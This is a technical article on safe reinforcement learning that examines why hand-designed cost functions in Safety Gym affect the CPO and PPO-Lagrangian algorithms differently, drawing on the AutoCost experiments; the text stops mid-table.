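# Why Hand-Designed Safety Costs Do Not Carry Over Between Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithms

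## Constrained reinforcement learning and the role of the cost function

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which measures harm or danger, and the agent must keep its total cost under a limit while it earns reward. Engineers usually write the cost by hand. *AutoCost* (He, Zhao and Liu, 2023) reported experiments in which a hand-written cost could suit one safe reinforcement learning algorithm and harm another. These results are hard to reconcile with the natural view that the cost is part of the problem statement, settled before anyone chooses an algorithm.

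### A robot among hazards

The AutoCost experiments used Safety Gym, a suite of simulated robot environments. OpenAI's release post, *Safety Gym* (2019), describes the suite as a way to measure progress towards agents that respect safety constraints while they train. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, describes its three robots. Point moves on a flat plane, with one actuator for turning and another for driving forwards or backwards. Car has two independently driven wheels and a free-rolling rear wheel, so even driving straight takes coordination. Doggo is a four-legged robot with three controls in each leg. The robots face one of three tasks: move to a marked area (Goal), press the correct button (Button), or push a box into a marked area (Push).

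The robot encounters rigid pillars, fragile vases, moving objects called gremlins, and hazards. Hazards are circles on the ground with no physical substance, so the robot can drive straight across them and the only consequence is a cost. The robot has motion sensors and a simulated lidar that registers the direction and distance of nearby objects.

The running example is the simplest case, in which the Point robot performs the Goal task among hazards. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) describes the first constrained level of this task, where eight hazards lie at random positions. When the robot reaches the goal, a new goal appears elsewhere and the hazards stay in place. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, after which the simulator shuffles the whole layout. A robot optimized only for speed cuts across the hazards to reach the goal.

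Researchers still use the example in newer software. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), the successor suite, kept all three robots, and *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) tests its method on Point and Car with lidar. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the navigation tasks to run on graphics processors.

### The constrained problem

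At each step the robot is in some state s, which here means its sensor readings, and takes an action a, a setting for its two actuators. A policy π assigns a probability to every action in every state. The environment then pays a reward. In the Goal task He and colleagues use the distance to the goal that the step has saved, plus 1 if the robot is inside the goal area. The return adds these rewards up over time with a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight:

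R(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

E is the expected value, an average over random layouts and the policy's random choices of action. The AutoCost experiments use γ = 0.99, so a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one.

An agent that maximises R(π) alone has no reason to avoid hazards. Designers can subtract a penalty from the reward for each unsafe step, but the right size of penalty is hard to guess. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) demonstrated this in *Constrained Policy Optimization* with a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a wide circle and had to stay inside a smaller safe region. A penalty weight of 1 produced policies that collected reward but incurred enormous costs, while a weight of 5 produced policies that avoided cost but never learned to earn any reward. Ray and colleagues explain that, in general, a designer cannot check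 before training which weight corresponds to the intended safety requirement.

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), the framework that researchers usually credit to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman, lets the designer state the requirement directly. Each step now yields a cost as well as a reward, and C(π) is the expected total of the costs, computed in the same way as R(π). The problem is to

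maximise R(π) over policies π, subject to C(π) ≤ d.

Here d is the cost limit, and the policies that satisfy it form the feasible set. Ray and colleagues assign a cost of 1 to each unsafe step, evaluate policies without discounting, and set d = 25, so on average no more than 25 of the 1,000 steps in an episode may be unsafe. Tomilin and colleagues keep the same limit in 2026 and call the bound on expected cumulative cost the most widely adopted approach in the field.

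The limit applies to the average cost across episodes, so a policy that spends 50 steps inside hazards in half of its episodes and none in the other half meets a limit of 25 exactly. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, contrast such limits with instantaneous constraints, which must hold at every step, such as a limit on motor torque when exceeding it once would break a robot's arm.

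### Specification and guidance

A cost function has two roles. It specifies what counts as unsafe, and someone not involved in training could use it to count violations. It also guides training, because the algorithm uses the costs to compute changes to the policy. A function can serve very well as a specification and still guide training poorly.

The indicator cost, which is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 elsewhere, specifies the safety requirement well but gives the learner little guidance, because a robot about to roll into a hazard receives the same zero as a robot on the far side of the arena. The learner discovers a hazard only by entering it, and must then trace the cost back to steering choices several steps earlier. He et al. compare this to the difficulty of learning from sparse rewards.

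A dense cost also gives a signal in safe states. One example from *AutoCost* charges the robot for every step that brings it closer to the nearest hazard:

c = max(previous distance − present distance, 0)

A cost for moving closer to a hazard gives feedback over most of the arena, well before the robot enters a hazard. It would be a bad specification, though, because it penalizes a robot for approaching a hazard that it will pass at a safe distance, but not for sitting still inside one.

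He and colleagues therefore give the two jobs separate names. The extrinsic cost is part of the CMDP and defines the safety requirement, and the experimenter counts violations using only this cost. The intrinsic cost is added during training solely to guide the learner. Their algorithm trains on the sum of the two. "Extrinsic" and "intrinsic" describe what a cost is for, whereas "indicator" and "dense" describe its shape.

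Some costs fit neither of those two shapes. *AutoCost* describes indicator costs in its main text, but its appendix defines the hazard cost as max(0, hazard radius − distance to the hazard), which is zero outside the circle and grows as the robot goes deeper. *CRAX* also includes hazard costs that grow with depth. Such a cost can guide a robot out of a hazard, but it gives no signal to a robot outside, which is also the main weakness of the indicator. The units change too, because an episode cost of 0.5 is now a sum of depths. It could come from a few shallow incursions or one deeper one, and it can't be read as half an unsafe step per episode on average.

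In 2017, before the terms for this separation were in use, Achiam and colleagues constrained a shaped cost, C + Δ, in place of the true cost C. The term Δ was the probability that the agent would enter an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps, as predicted by a model that they updated during training. They wanted a margin for approximation errors, and they noted that Δ also smoothed out a sparse constraint. Because Δ is never negative, any policy that keeps C + Δ under the limit also keeps C under it. When they measured results by the true cost, the shaped version kept the agent closer to its limit. However, adding Δ shrinks the feasible set and may reduce reward. Ray and colleagues left Δ out when they brought the algorithm to Safety Gym.

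### Why a limit of zero is special

A limit of 25 allows violations by design. With a limit of zero, a constraint on the average becomes a constraint on every step, provided that no cost is negative. Let N be the total cost of an episode, which then cannot be negative either. If the expected value of N is zero, N must equal zero with probability one, because any chance of a positive total would make the expected value positive. Since N is a sum of nonnegative costs, each cost must also be zero, so the robot enters a hazard with probability zero. The same holds with discounting, because every weight in the sum is still positive.

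This is the ground for the remark by He and colleagues that strictly meeting a zero limit in expectation is equivalent to state-wise safety, a requirement that holds at every state the agent visits. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove a related inequality that covers other limits too:

probability of at least one unsafe step ≤ expected number of unsafe steps

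With an indicator cost and no discount, the right-hand side is the expected total cost. If that total is 25, the inequality is trivially true, since no probability exceeds 1. If it is 0.5, at most half of all episodes contain a violation. If it is 0.01, at most one in a hundred does, and if it is zero, none do.

Wachi and colleagues note that it is important to their proofs that costs are never negative, a condition that is easy to break by accident. Dropping the maximum from the dense cost above gives c = previous distance − present distance, which is positive when the robot approaches a hazard and negative when it retreats. Over an episode, without discounting, the intermediate distances cancel, and the total is the distance at the start minus the distance at the end. A robot can therefore drive through three hazards, finish further from the nearest one than it began, and record a negative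 total, which satisfies a limit of zero. When He and colleagues tried this cost, neither of the algorithms they tested brought the extrinsic cost down to zero, which they attributed to the negative values. The general definition of a CMDP in Achiam and colleagues allows a cost to be any real number, so a designer who wants to use the zero-limit argument has to require non-negative costs separately.

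The argument concerns the true expected value, but a training run only provides samples. Ray and colleagues collect 30,000 steps, or 30 episodes, per update for Point and Car. A policy that enters a hazard in one episode out of twenty would still complete 30 episodes in a row without entering one about 21% of the time. When researchers report zero violation, they mean that they observed none in the sampled episodes, which is stronger evidence when it covers more episodes and more training runs.

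### After training and during it

In this literature, "zero violation" usually means that the trained policy incurs no extrinsic cost. The robot may still have driven through hazards thousands of times during training. Ray and colleagues argue that algorithms that neither store past experience nor model the environment must keep encountering unsafe events to learn about them.

They therefore measure safety during training separately, using the cost rate, which is the sum of all costs since training began divided by the number of steps. With a limit of 25 and episodes of 1,000 steps, a cost rate of 0.025 means that the average cost per training episode met the limit. They acknowledge that a run that swings wildly between safe and unsafe can have the same cost rate as a steady one. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) observes that many benchmark studies consider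 only the return and cost of the final policy.

Wachi and colleagues sort algorithms by whether theory guarantees safety during training, after convergence, or both. They list neither guarantee for the two algorithms in the AutoCost experiments. The zero-violation claims in *AutoCost* apply to converged policies. Safety after convergence is enough if training happens in a simulator and only the finished policy runs on a physical robot, but not if the robot learns around people.

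### Two algorithms for one problem

PPO-Lagrangian comes from Ray and colleagues, who combined proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method that improves a policy through a series of small changes, with a Lagrange multiplier λ. The multiplier is a weight on the cost, and it rises while the cost exceeds its limit. The algorithm looks for a solution to

max over π, min over λ ≥ 0, of R(π) − λ(C(π) − d).

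Kushwaha and colleagues show that, for any fixed λ, the Lagrangian problem is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward r − λc. PPO-Lagrangian is therefore a penalty method that adjusts the penalty weight λ automatically, so the designer doesn't have to guess whether it should be 1 or 5.

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), the algorithm of Achiam and colleagues, keeps the constraint as a constraint in every update. From the current policy πₖ it seeks the nearby policy π that solves

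maximise E[Aʳ(s, a)], subject to C(πₖ) + E[Aᶜ(s, a)] / (1 − γ) ≤ d and D(π, πₖ) ≤ δ.

The advantage Aʳ(s, a) is the extra return from taking action a in state s, compared with the current policy's average return there, and Aᶜ is the same quantity for cost. The left-hand side of the first condition therefore predicts the new policy's total cost. D measures how far the new action probabilities are from the old ones, and the small number δ caps that difference. Achiam and colleagues designed CPO to keep policies close to the cost limit during training as well as at the end. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) is a recent paper that builds on CPO.

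Both algorithms take the same reward, cost and limit, and both aim for the same constrained optimum. If they reached it exactly, guidance from an intrinsic cost would be useless. With d = 0 and no negative costs, the extrinsic cost would already rule out every violation. Adding a non-negative intrinsic cost could only remove policies from the feasible set, which might lower the best attainable reward but could never raise it. An intrinsic cost can help only because real learners fall short of the optimum, since they train neural networks in small steps on a limited number of episodes.

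PPO-Lagrangian and CPO also fall short in different ways. Ray and colleagues ran both algorithms on 18 Safety Gym environments with the same indicator cost and the same limit of 25, and scaled the results so that PPO without any constraint scores 1. PPO-Lagrangian had an average return of 0.24 and an average excess over the cost limit of 0.026. CPO earned much more reward, with a return of 0.784, but violated the limit far more, with an excess of 0.593. Ray and colleagues caution that their hand-tuned settings may not show either algorithm at its best. It remains an open question whether the same guidance can serve both algorithms, and why the cost that works best for one would differ from the cost that works best for the other if both are solving the same constrained problem.

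## Experiments where a cost suited one algorithm and harmed another

In the AutoCost experiments with hand-written costs, He and colleagues first trained CPO and PPO-Lagrangian in Safety Gym on the original extrinsic cost for about 15 million steps, once with a cost limit of 0.5 and once with a limit of zero. Both algorithms reduced the average cost per episode to about 0.5 under the first limit, but under the zero limit both still committed violations after their learning curves had levelled off.

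A cost limit of zero is harder to meet than a limit of 0.5 for an algorithm that learns from samples. Some updates leave the policy slightly above the limit and others slightly below. Around 0.5 these errors can cancel, so that the average cost matches the limit. No policy can have a cost below zero, so around zero every error raises the average. He and colleagues noticed that the algorithms oscillated around the limit. As remedies, they tried setting the limit lower than the real requirement and rewriting the cost.

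### Limits below zero

The experiments used cost limits of −0.1 and −1. No policy can meet either limit, because the extrinsic cost is never negative. The cost therefore exceeds the limit at every update, even when the robot has not touched a hazard.

With a limit of −0.1, CPO came close to zero violation, and with −1 it reached zero but lost a lot of reward. PPO-Lagrangian behaved much as it had with a limit of zero. He and colleagues explain that a negative limit makes CPO update on the constraint alone, while PPO-Lagrangian keeps applying roughly the same penalty. They conclude that tuning the limit can help CPO, with a large loss of reward, but can't help Lagrangian methods. They tested two negative limits on one Lagrangian algorithm, which is limited evidence for a conclusion about Lagrangian methods in general.

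Other researchers have seen CPO and PPO-Lagrangian behave differently under the same cost and limit. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares its method with both, using a limit of 0.5 because the two algorithms seemed to perform poorly with smaller limits. In two simple environments, CPO converged to the best policy roughly within the limit, while PPO-Lagrangian did not converge, probably because its multiplier adjusted too slowly. In four other environments, neither algorithm converged within a million steps. These results are averages over only three runs.

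CPO was the less safe of the two algorithms with the indicator cost and limit of 25 that Ray and colleagues used, but it was the safer one in the AutoCost runs with negative limits. A designer therefore can't choose a cost by assuming that one algorithm is always safer than the other.

### Costs for approaching a hazard

He and colleagues then turned to the cost itself and trained both algorithms on the dense cost for moving closer to a hazard. If hₜ is the robot's distance from the nearest hazard at step t, this cost is

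c = max(hₜ₋₁ − hₜ, 0).

The clipped cost uses a maximum to cut off negative values. CPO trained on it converged quickly to zero violation, but its reward was poor. PPO-Lagrangian came close to zero violation by the end of training, with a reward that He and colleagues considered satisfying. They concluded that a cost may suit one algorithm and harm another.

He and colleagues also tested two variants, which they describe only in the preprint's appendix. One was the signed cost, hₜ₋₁ − hₜ without the maximum, which did not bring either algorithm to zero violation. The other was an indicator of not moving away, which is 1 when hₜ₋₁ − hₜ ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise. With this indicator, both algorithms were safe or nearly safe, but their reward collapsed.

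Three short paths show how differently these costs rank the same behaviour. Each path has five distance readings, where 0 means the robot is in the hazard.

| Path | Distance to nearest hazard | Enters the hazard? | Signed total | Clipped total | Total for not moving away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 2, 0, 1, 4 | Yes | −1 | 3 | 2 |
| B | 3, 2, 1, 2, 3 | No | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | No | 0 | 0 | 4 |

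On path A, the robot moves closer by 1 and then 2, then away by 1 and then 3. The signed costs are 1, 2, −1 and −3, which add up to −1. The clipped cost replaces the negative numbers with zero, for a total of 3. The indicator cost counts the two steps that move the robot closer, for a total of 2.

With the signed cost, all three paths satisfy a limit of zero, including path A, which enters the hazard. Path A has the lowest total because the robot retreats so far afterwards. Adding an extrinsic indicator cost would not exclude path A. The robot spends one step in the hazard, so the path's total rises from −1 to 0, which is still within the limit.

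Discounting makes the ranking worse. With γ = 0.99, the value in the AutoCost experiments, the signed totals become about −0.91 for path A, 0.04 for path B and 0 for path C. Path B now breaks the limit because the robot approaches first and retreats later, and later steps count for slightly less. The constraint therefore rules out a safe detour while allowing a drive through the hazard. Even a perfect algorithm could satisfy it and still violate the extrinsic constraint, so the fact that both learners failed on the signed cost reveals little about how they differ.

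The clipped cost has the opposite fault. With a limit of zero, it excludes path A, but it also excludes path B only because that path passes within a distance of 1 of the hazard. Only the robot that stands still satisfies the limit. More generally, a robot with a clipped cost of zero can never reduce its distance from the nearest hazard. If it starts outside the hazards, it will never enter one, as the designer wants. But among several hazards, moving away from one soon means moving towards another, and the robot must then stop unless it can get away from all of them. Very few of the policies that satisfy this constraint are useful for reaching goals.

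The context implies that He and colleagues kept the limit on the clipped cost at zero. If so, CPO's poor reward in the main comparison is close to the best possible within that limit, and PPO-Lagrangian could hardly have earned a good reward without exceeding it. PPO-Lagrangian would then have done well on the extrinsic cost and the reward because it did not fully satisfy its training constraint.

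The plots in He et al. fit this reading, since the return axis for the clipped cost extends down to −20. In the Goal task, the return can be negative only if the robot moves away from its goals more than it moves towards them. If these runs used the Goal task, some policies apparently drove the robot away from the goal, as one would expect when approaching a hazard incurs a cost and retreating does not.

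Raising the limit on the clipped cost would not reliably separate safe behavior from unsafe behavior, because the cost also grows with the length of the path. In the example, a limit of 2 accepts the two safe paths and rejects the unsafe one. But a robot that follows path B twice accumulates a cost of 4, which is more than the robot on path A accumulates by entering the hazard once. Over an episode of 1,000 steps, a robot that moves constantly and avoids hazards would accumulate a higher clipped cost than a mostly idle one that occasionally enters a hazard.

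The indicator of not moving away assigns the highest cost to path C. Over a full episode, a robot parked at a safe distance would accumulate a cost of 1,000, while a robot moving in and out of a hazard would accumulate about 500 if it spent half its steps retreating. To incur no cost, a robot would have to get further from its nearest hazard at every step, which explains why reward collapsed.

It is not entirely clear which cost He and colleagues used here. Their text describes a cost for getting closer, but their formula uses "greater than or equal to", so it also penalizes a robot that stays where it is. With a strict inequality, path C would have a cost of 0 and standing still would be the easiest way to comply. Reward could collapse under either version, so the results don't show which one they used.

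The indicator also changed the size of the cost. A robot that closes a distance of 1 over 100 steps accumulates a total of 1 under the clipped cost and 100 under the indicator. PPO-Lagrangian earned a satisfactory reward with the clipped cost and almost none with the indicator. The difference could come from the larger total, from the penalty for standing still, or from the loss of information about how fast the robot was approaching. He and colleagues report only one scale for each cost, so their experiment can't separate these explanations. Later work tunes the scale during training. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* describes a method that raises the weight on an intrinsic cost when the learner has been underestimating future costs, and lowers it when the learner has been overestimating them.

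### Safety margins

A more conventional design is a safety margin, which assigns a cost once the robot comes within a set distance of the hazard. Unlike the clipped cost, a margin adds no cost in the rest of the arena. Path B would have zero cost if the margin were narrower than 1.

He and colleagues tested margins of 1.25, 1.5, 1.75 and 3 times with PPO-Lagrangian and compared them with IC4SRL, the intrinsic cost that their automatic search had produced. The margin of 3 times and IC4SRL both reached zero violation after convergence, but IC4SRL achieved much better reward. They do not report zero violation for any of the smaller margins.

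This result qualifies He and colleagues' earlier statement that none of their hand-designed costs achieved both zero violation and satisfying reward. The widest margin did achieve zero violation. Whether its reward was satisfying is a matter of judgement, since they set no threshold and acknowledge that IC4SRL also lowered the reward of both algorithms. Their evidence supports the narrower claim that no hand-designed cost they tried both eliminated violations and matched the searched cost on reward.

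Even that comparison favours the searched cost. If the multiples refer to the radius of the hazard, the area in which the robot incurs a cost grows with their square, so the four margins cover about 1.6, 2.3, 3.1 and 9 times the area of the hazard itself. The experiments did not test a margin of 2 or 2.5, and one of them might have reached zero violation while leaving the robot more room to drive. IC4SRL, by contrast, had the highest reward of all the candidates that reached zero violation in a search that began with 50 candidates and ran for seven stages. He and colleagues suggest that this selection may explain its advantage in reward.

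The differences in safety between the margins were also small in absolute terms. The axis for extrinsic cost ends at 0.12 in this comparison, compared with 1.5 for the original cost with a limit of zero, so any visible gap between two margins is at most about a tenth of a unit per episode. A gap of that size matters to a designer who needs zero violation, but one who could tolerate rare, shallow incursions might prefer a narrower margin.

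He and colleagues also object to margins because the designer must know the size of each hazard and the robot's distance from it at every step. They consider this unrealistic in practice, whereas IC4SRL uses only lidar readings. The objection is fair for a robot that trains in an unfamiliar building, but it is weaker in their own experiments, where the simulator already uses the radius and the distance to compute the extrinsic cost. The trained policy needs neither quantity, since the cost is used only in training.

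Results for CPO with the same set of margins would be the most useful for judging whether one cost can serve several algorithms. The appendix contains a further comparison of margins, but He and colleagues attribute it to CPO in the text and to PPO-Lagrangian in the caption, so it is unclear how CPO responds to a margin.

The following table collects the results for all the limits and hand-written costs.

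| Design | Effect on CPO | Effect on PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|
| Extrinsic cost, limit 0.5 | Average cost falls to about 0.5 | Average cost falls to about 0.5 |
| Extrinsic cost, limit 0 | Violations remain | Violations remain |
| Extrinsic cost, limit −0.1 | Near-zero violation, large loss of reward | Little change from limit 0 |
| Extrinsic cost, limit −1 | Zero violation, large loss of reward | Little change from limit 0 |
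| Clipped cost | Zero violation, poor reward | Near-zero violation, satisfactory reward |
| Signed cost | Violations remain | Violations remain |
| Indicator of not moving away | Safe or nearly safe, reward collapses | Safe or nearly safe, reward collapses |
| Margins of 1.25, 1.5 and 1.75 times | Unclear, because text and caption disagree | No report of zero violation |
| Margin of 3 times | Unclear, because text and caption disagree | Zero violation, lower reward than IC4SRL |

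### The strength of the evidence

The clipped cost is the only clear evidence in the table that a hand-written cost can suit one algorithm and harm another. The signed cost failed with both algorithms, the indicator of not moving away ruined the reward of both, and the margins gave clear results only for PPO-Lagrangian. The negative limits did produce a difference between the algorithms, but they changed the limit, not the cost function.

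"Harm" in that claim means lower reward. On safety, CPO did better with the clipped cost: it quickly reached zero violations, while PPO-Lagrangian only came close. An engineer who could not accept a single violation would reject PPO-Lagrangian's result and prefer CPO's, if the robot still did something useful. The experiment is good evidence that the two algorithms trade off reward and safety differently under the same cost. Which algorithm the cost suits depends on how much reward a violation is worth.

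The evidence also comes from learning curves, with few details about the runs behind them. He and colleagues report using five seeds, meaning five training runs from different random starting points, to test IC4SRL on new tasks and robots, but they do not state the number of seeds or the environment for their comparisons of limits, hand-written costs and margins. The environment was probably the Point robot performing the Goal task among hazards, because they ran their search there. The number of seeds matters because results in this field vary between runs, so a difference between two single runs would be much weaker evidence than a difference between two five-run averages.

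The plot for the clipped cost has one curve per algorithm and none for the original cost, so readers must judge how much reward CPO lost from other plots, which may come from a different environment. He et al. describe the outcomes as "near zero" and "satisfying" without giving final values. The runs with the clipped cost lasted roughly 10 million steps, fewer than the runs with limits of 0.5 and zero. With more training, PPO-Lagrangian's remaining violations might have disappeared or persisted at a low level.

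In their main text, He and colleagues blame the remaining violations on the sparsity of indicator extrinsic costs, but the hazard cost in their appendix grows with depth. The costs in their plots fit the appendix better. For the Point robot among hazards, the cost axis in their plot of all the algorithms, including unconstrained PPO, ends at about 6 per episode. The equivalent axis in Ray and colleagues, who used an indicator cost, reaches about 80. Fewer or smaller hazards could also produce lower numbers, so the comparison is only suggestive.

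If the appendix is right, the experiments did not test a true indicator cost. The argument about sparsity still holds in a weaker form, because a depth cost also gives no warning outside the hazard, but a jump from 0 to 1 at the edge can't have caused the algorithms to fail. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) argues that CPO assumes a continuous cost, and that its own method better handles sparse signals that record only failure or no failure. The depth cost is continuous at the edge, and CPO still failed to reach zero violation with it.

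The experiments also cover only CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, two members of a large family. He and colleagues cite several others that they did not train, including FOCOPS, which simplifies CPO's update, and a Lagrangian method that adjusts its multiplier with a feedback controller. One Lagrangian algorithm and one with a built-in constraint are enough to refute the idea that a cost must work equally well for every algorithm, but too few to predict what the clipped cost would do to a third. He and colleagues also used only these two algorithms to search for IC4SRL, and they say that other methods may need a more conservative cost.

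There is no known independent replication of the comparisons or public release of the AutoCost code. Searches for both have been brief, particularly for work from 2025 and 2026, so a replication may exist. The nearest follow-up is *E2CFD*, in which Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) use a large language model to write cost functions. They trained CPO, PPO-Lagrangian and three other constrained algorithms on a version of the Point robot's Goal task with fixed hazard positions, using three seeds and a million steps per run.

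With a limit of 10, four of the five constrained algorithms met the safety requirement. With a limit of zero, CPO kept its costs low in more episodes than any other method but performed very poorly on the task. CPO also gave up reward for safety in the AutoCost runs with negative limits or the clipped cost. In the AutoCost runs with a limit of zero, however, it continued to violate the constraint. The fixed hazards may explain this difference, because a robot can memorize where they are.

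Wang and colleagues also compared several hand-designed functions and found that the best one for safety was not the best one for completing the task. This supports He and colleagues' complaint that good costs are hard to write by hand. But Wang and colleagues added each function to the reward as a penalty and trained ordinary PPO on the result. They never gave the same hand-designed cost to two constrained algorithms, so their experiment can't confirm or refute the difference He and colleagues found between algorithms with the clipped cost.

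## How two algorithms turn the same cost into different behaviour

PPO-Lagrangian and CPO both start an update by running the current policy for a batch of episodes, totalling 30,000 steps in the AutoCost experiments. From the batch they estimate the expected total cost J_c, the reward gradient g and the cost gradient b. The gradients are the directions in which changing the policy's parameters raises reward and cost fastest. The two algorithms can move the policy in different directions even when they start from the same values of J_c, g and b.

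### The PPO-Lagrangian update

PPO-Lagrangian moves the parameters in the direction

g − λb

and adjusts the multiplier by the rule

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_c − d)),

where η is a learning rate and the maximum keeps λ from becoming negative. The cost limit d appears only in the rule for λ. A batch that exceeds the limit by a wide margin therefore has a delayed effect: it raises λ a little, and the higher λ tilts later updates towards lower cost. Unless λ has hit zero along the way, it equals its starting value plus η times the sum of all past excesses.

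With a limit of zero and no negative costs, J_c − d is never negative, so λ never falls. It becomes a running total of every violation since training began. If the average cost is 5 for the first 100 updates and η is 0.05, λ rises by 25 and stays there, even if the policy incurs no further cost.

Common software uses a variant of this rule. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) describes training PPO-Lagrangian with OmniSafe, a library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms. Each update to the multiplier λ takes one step of Adam, an optimiser that divides each gradient by a running measure of its recent size, and then sets λ to zero if it is negative. The paper describes no upper bound. When the cost limit is zero, λ cannot fall under this variant either, because Adam averages gradients that all push λ upwards. This averaging can also keep λ rising for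 a few updates after the cost has reached zero.

A cost signal can influence PPO-Lagrangian through b, which depends on when each cost occurred, or through the multiplier λ, which depends only on the average cost. Tetteh and Fleming added a warning signal only to the update of λ. The signal came from CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a description, such as a car about to hit a barrier. They found that it had a negligible effect on λ. They also point out that averaging over an epoch discards the order of events, so the learner could not have used even a score that rose before every crash to work out which actions to change. He et al. add their intrinsic cost to the extrinsic cost at every step, so it affects both b and λ.

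### The CPO update

CPO approximates the reward and the cost by straight lines around the current parameters. It then looks for the step Δ that solves

maximise g·Δ, subject to (J_c − d) + b·Δ ≤ 0,

within a trust region, which is a bound on how far the policy may move in one update. If the best step for reward already meets the predicted cost limit, CPO takes it. If that step would break the limit, CPO uses part of its movement to lower the cost and the rest to gain reward. If no step inside the trust region can meet the limit, CPO takes a recovery step, which moves as far as allowed in the direction that lowers cost fastest.

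CPO does not carry a multiplier over between updates. It computes each step from the current excess, J_c − d, so a large excess has its full effect immediately and stops affecting updates once it is gone.

Achiam and colleagues first derived a more cautious update, which guaranteed that every new policy would satisfy the constraints as long as the initial policy did. Its steps would have been too small in practice, so they replaced its penalty on policy change with a trust region. The resulting CPO update has a weaker guarantee:

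new cost ≤ d + √(2δ) · γε / (1 − γ)²

Here δ is the size of the trust region, and ε is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the new policy's average cost advantage. With the AutoCost settings of δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the bound is d + 1,400ε. Even if ε were 0.001, the bound would allow a discounted cost 1.4 above the limit. The bound therefore gives almost no assurance to a designer who needs zero violation, although actual violations may be far smaller.

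### One update worked by hand

Suppose a policy has two parameters. Increasing the first raises the cost and does not affect the reward, so b = (1, 0). Increasing the second raises the reward and does not affect the cost, so g = (0, 1). The largest allowed step has length 0.2.

If the cost exceeds the limit by 0.1, CPO must lower the first parameter by at least 0.1. That leaves √(0.2² − 0.1²) ≈ 0.17 for the second parameter, so the step is (−0.10, 0.17). By CPO's estimate, this step removes the whole excess and still increases reward.

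If the cost exceeds the limit by 0.5, no step of length 0.2 can remove the excess, so CPO takes the recovery step (−0.2, 0) and gains no reward. This lowers the excess to 0.3, and a second recovery step lowers it to 0.1. The reward then affects the next update again.

PPO-Lagrangian with λ = 1 moves in the direction (−1, 1). Scaled to the same length, its step is (−0.14, 0.14), whatever the excess.

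| Cost above the limit | CPO step | PPO-Lagrangian step, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0.20) | (−0.14, 0.14) |
| 0.1 | (−0.10, 0.17) | (−0.14, 0.14) |
| 0.2 | (−0.20, 0) | (−0.14, 0.14) |
| 0.5 | (−0.20, 0) | (−0.14, 0.14) |

The excess affects PPO-Lagrangian's next step only slightly. With η = 0.1 and the plain rule, λ becomes 1.01 after an excess of 0.1 and 1.05 after an excess of 0.5. The resulting steps differ by less than 0.003 in each parameter. The direction changes much only after many high-cost batches, and the reward still influences it at any finite λ.

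In practice, reward and cost often conflict. Suppose the reward gradient is (0.6, 0.8), so that lowering the first parameter reduces reward as well as cost. The recovery step (−0.2, 0) now reduces reward by 0.12, and a long series of such steps can undo what the policy has already learned about the task. A PPO-Lagrangian step of the same length, with λ = 1, is about (−0.09, 0.18) and increases reward by 0.09.

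### Why a strict dense cost could stall CPO

The example suggests why CPO earned so little reward with the clipped cost for approaching a hazard, while PPO-Lagrangian did much better. Hardly any useful policy keeps the clipped cost at zero, so nearly every batch exceeds the limit, and the excess over 1,000 steps may be far more than one update can remove. CPO would then take repeated recovery steps, which would train it to stop approaching hazards without regard to the goal. PPO-Lagrangian would keep following the reward gradient while its multiplier grew.

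Random actions make the constraint even harder to meet. During training, both algorithms sample actions from a probability distribution, so even a robot that has learned to stay put will jitter, sometimes towards a hazard.

This explanation is an inference, because He and colleagues attribute the difference under the dense cost only to "different algorithmic designs". It matches their account of CPO under a negative limit, where, as with a strict dense cost, every useful policy exceeds the limit. However, they report neither the value of λ nor how often CPO took a recovery step.

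One of their results complicates the argument. The searched cost, IC4SRL, comes from a network that ends in a sigmoid function, so it is always above zero and its total can never meet a limit of zero. He and colleagues observed that neither algorithm brought the combined intrinsic and extrinsic cost down to zero. Yet CPO trained with IC4SRL still learned to reach goals with the Point robot, with some loss of reward, so a cost that stays above its limit is evidently not enough to stall CPO. If recovery steps are the cause, the size of the excess must matter, because a small excess leaves room in the trust region to improve reward, whereas the clipped cost may not.

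Counting recovery steps would test this directly. If this explanation is right, CPO should take them in nearly every update with the clipped cost and much less often with IC4SRL. PPO-Lagrangian did well with the clipped cost, but the runs ended after about 330 updates. Because λ must keep rising for as long as the robot approaches hazards, PPO-Lagrangian should also lose reward with enough further training, unless the multiplier's learning rate is too low for the change to be visible.

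### The scale of the cost

Multiplying every cost by 10 does not change which states are unsafe. If the limit on total cost is zero, it does not change the feasible set either, because ten times a total is zero exactly when the total is zero. If the limit is 25, it tightens the limit to 2.5 in the old units, unless the designer also raises the limit to 250.

With a cost limit of zero, CPO's linearised constraint is J_c + b·Δ ≤ 0. Multiplying the costs by 10 multiplies both terms by 10, so the set of allowed steps stays the same. The recovery step is also unchanged, because its direction does not depend on the length of b and the trust region sets the step's length.

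The scale of the cost affects PPO-Lagrangian through both the multiplier λ and the policy update. The penalty in the policy update is λ times the cost. Under plain gradient ascent, making the cost ten times larger also makes λ grow ten times as fast, so if λ starts at zero, the penalty becomes 100 times larger. Adam removes most of the effect on λ's growth because it divides the gradient by its typical size. The larger cost still enters the policy update directly, so the penalty becomes about ten times larger.

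In the two-parameter example, suppose the limit is zero, λ starts at zero, η is 0.1, and the cost in the original units stays at 0.1 for ten updates.

| Algorithm | Cost multiplied by | λ after ten updates | Next step |
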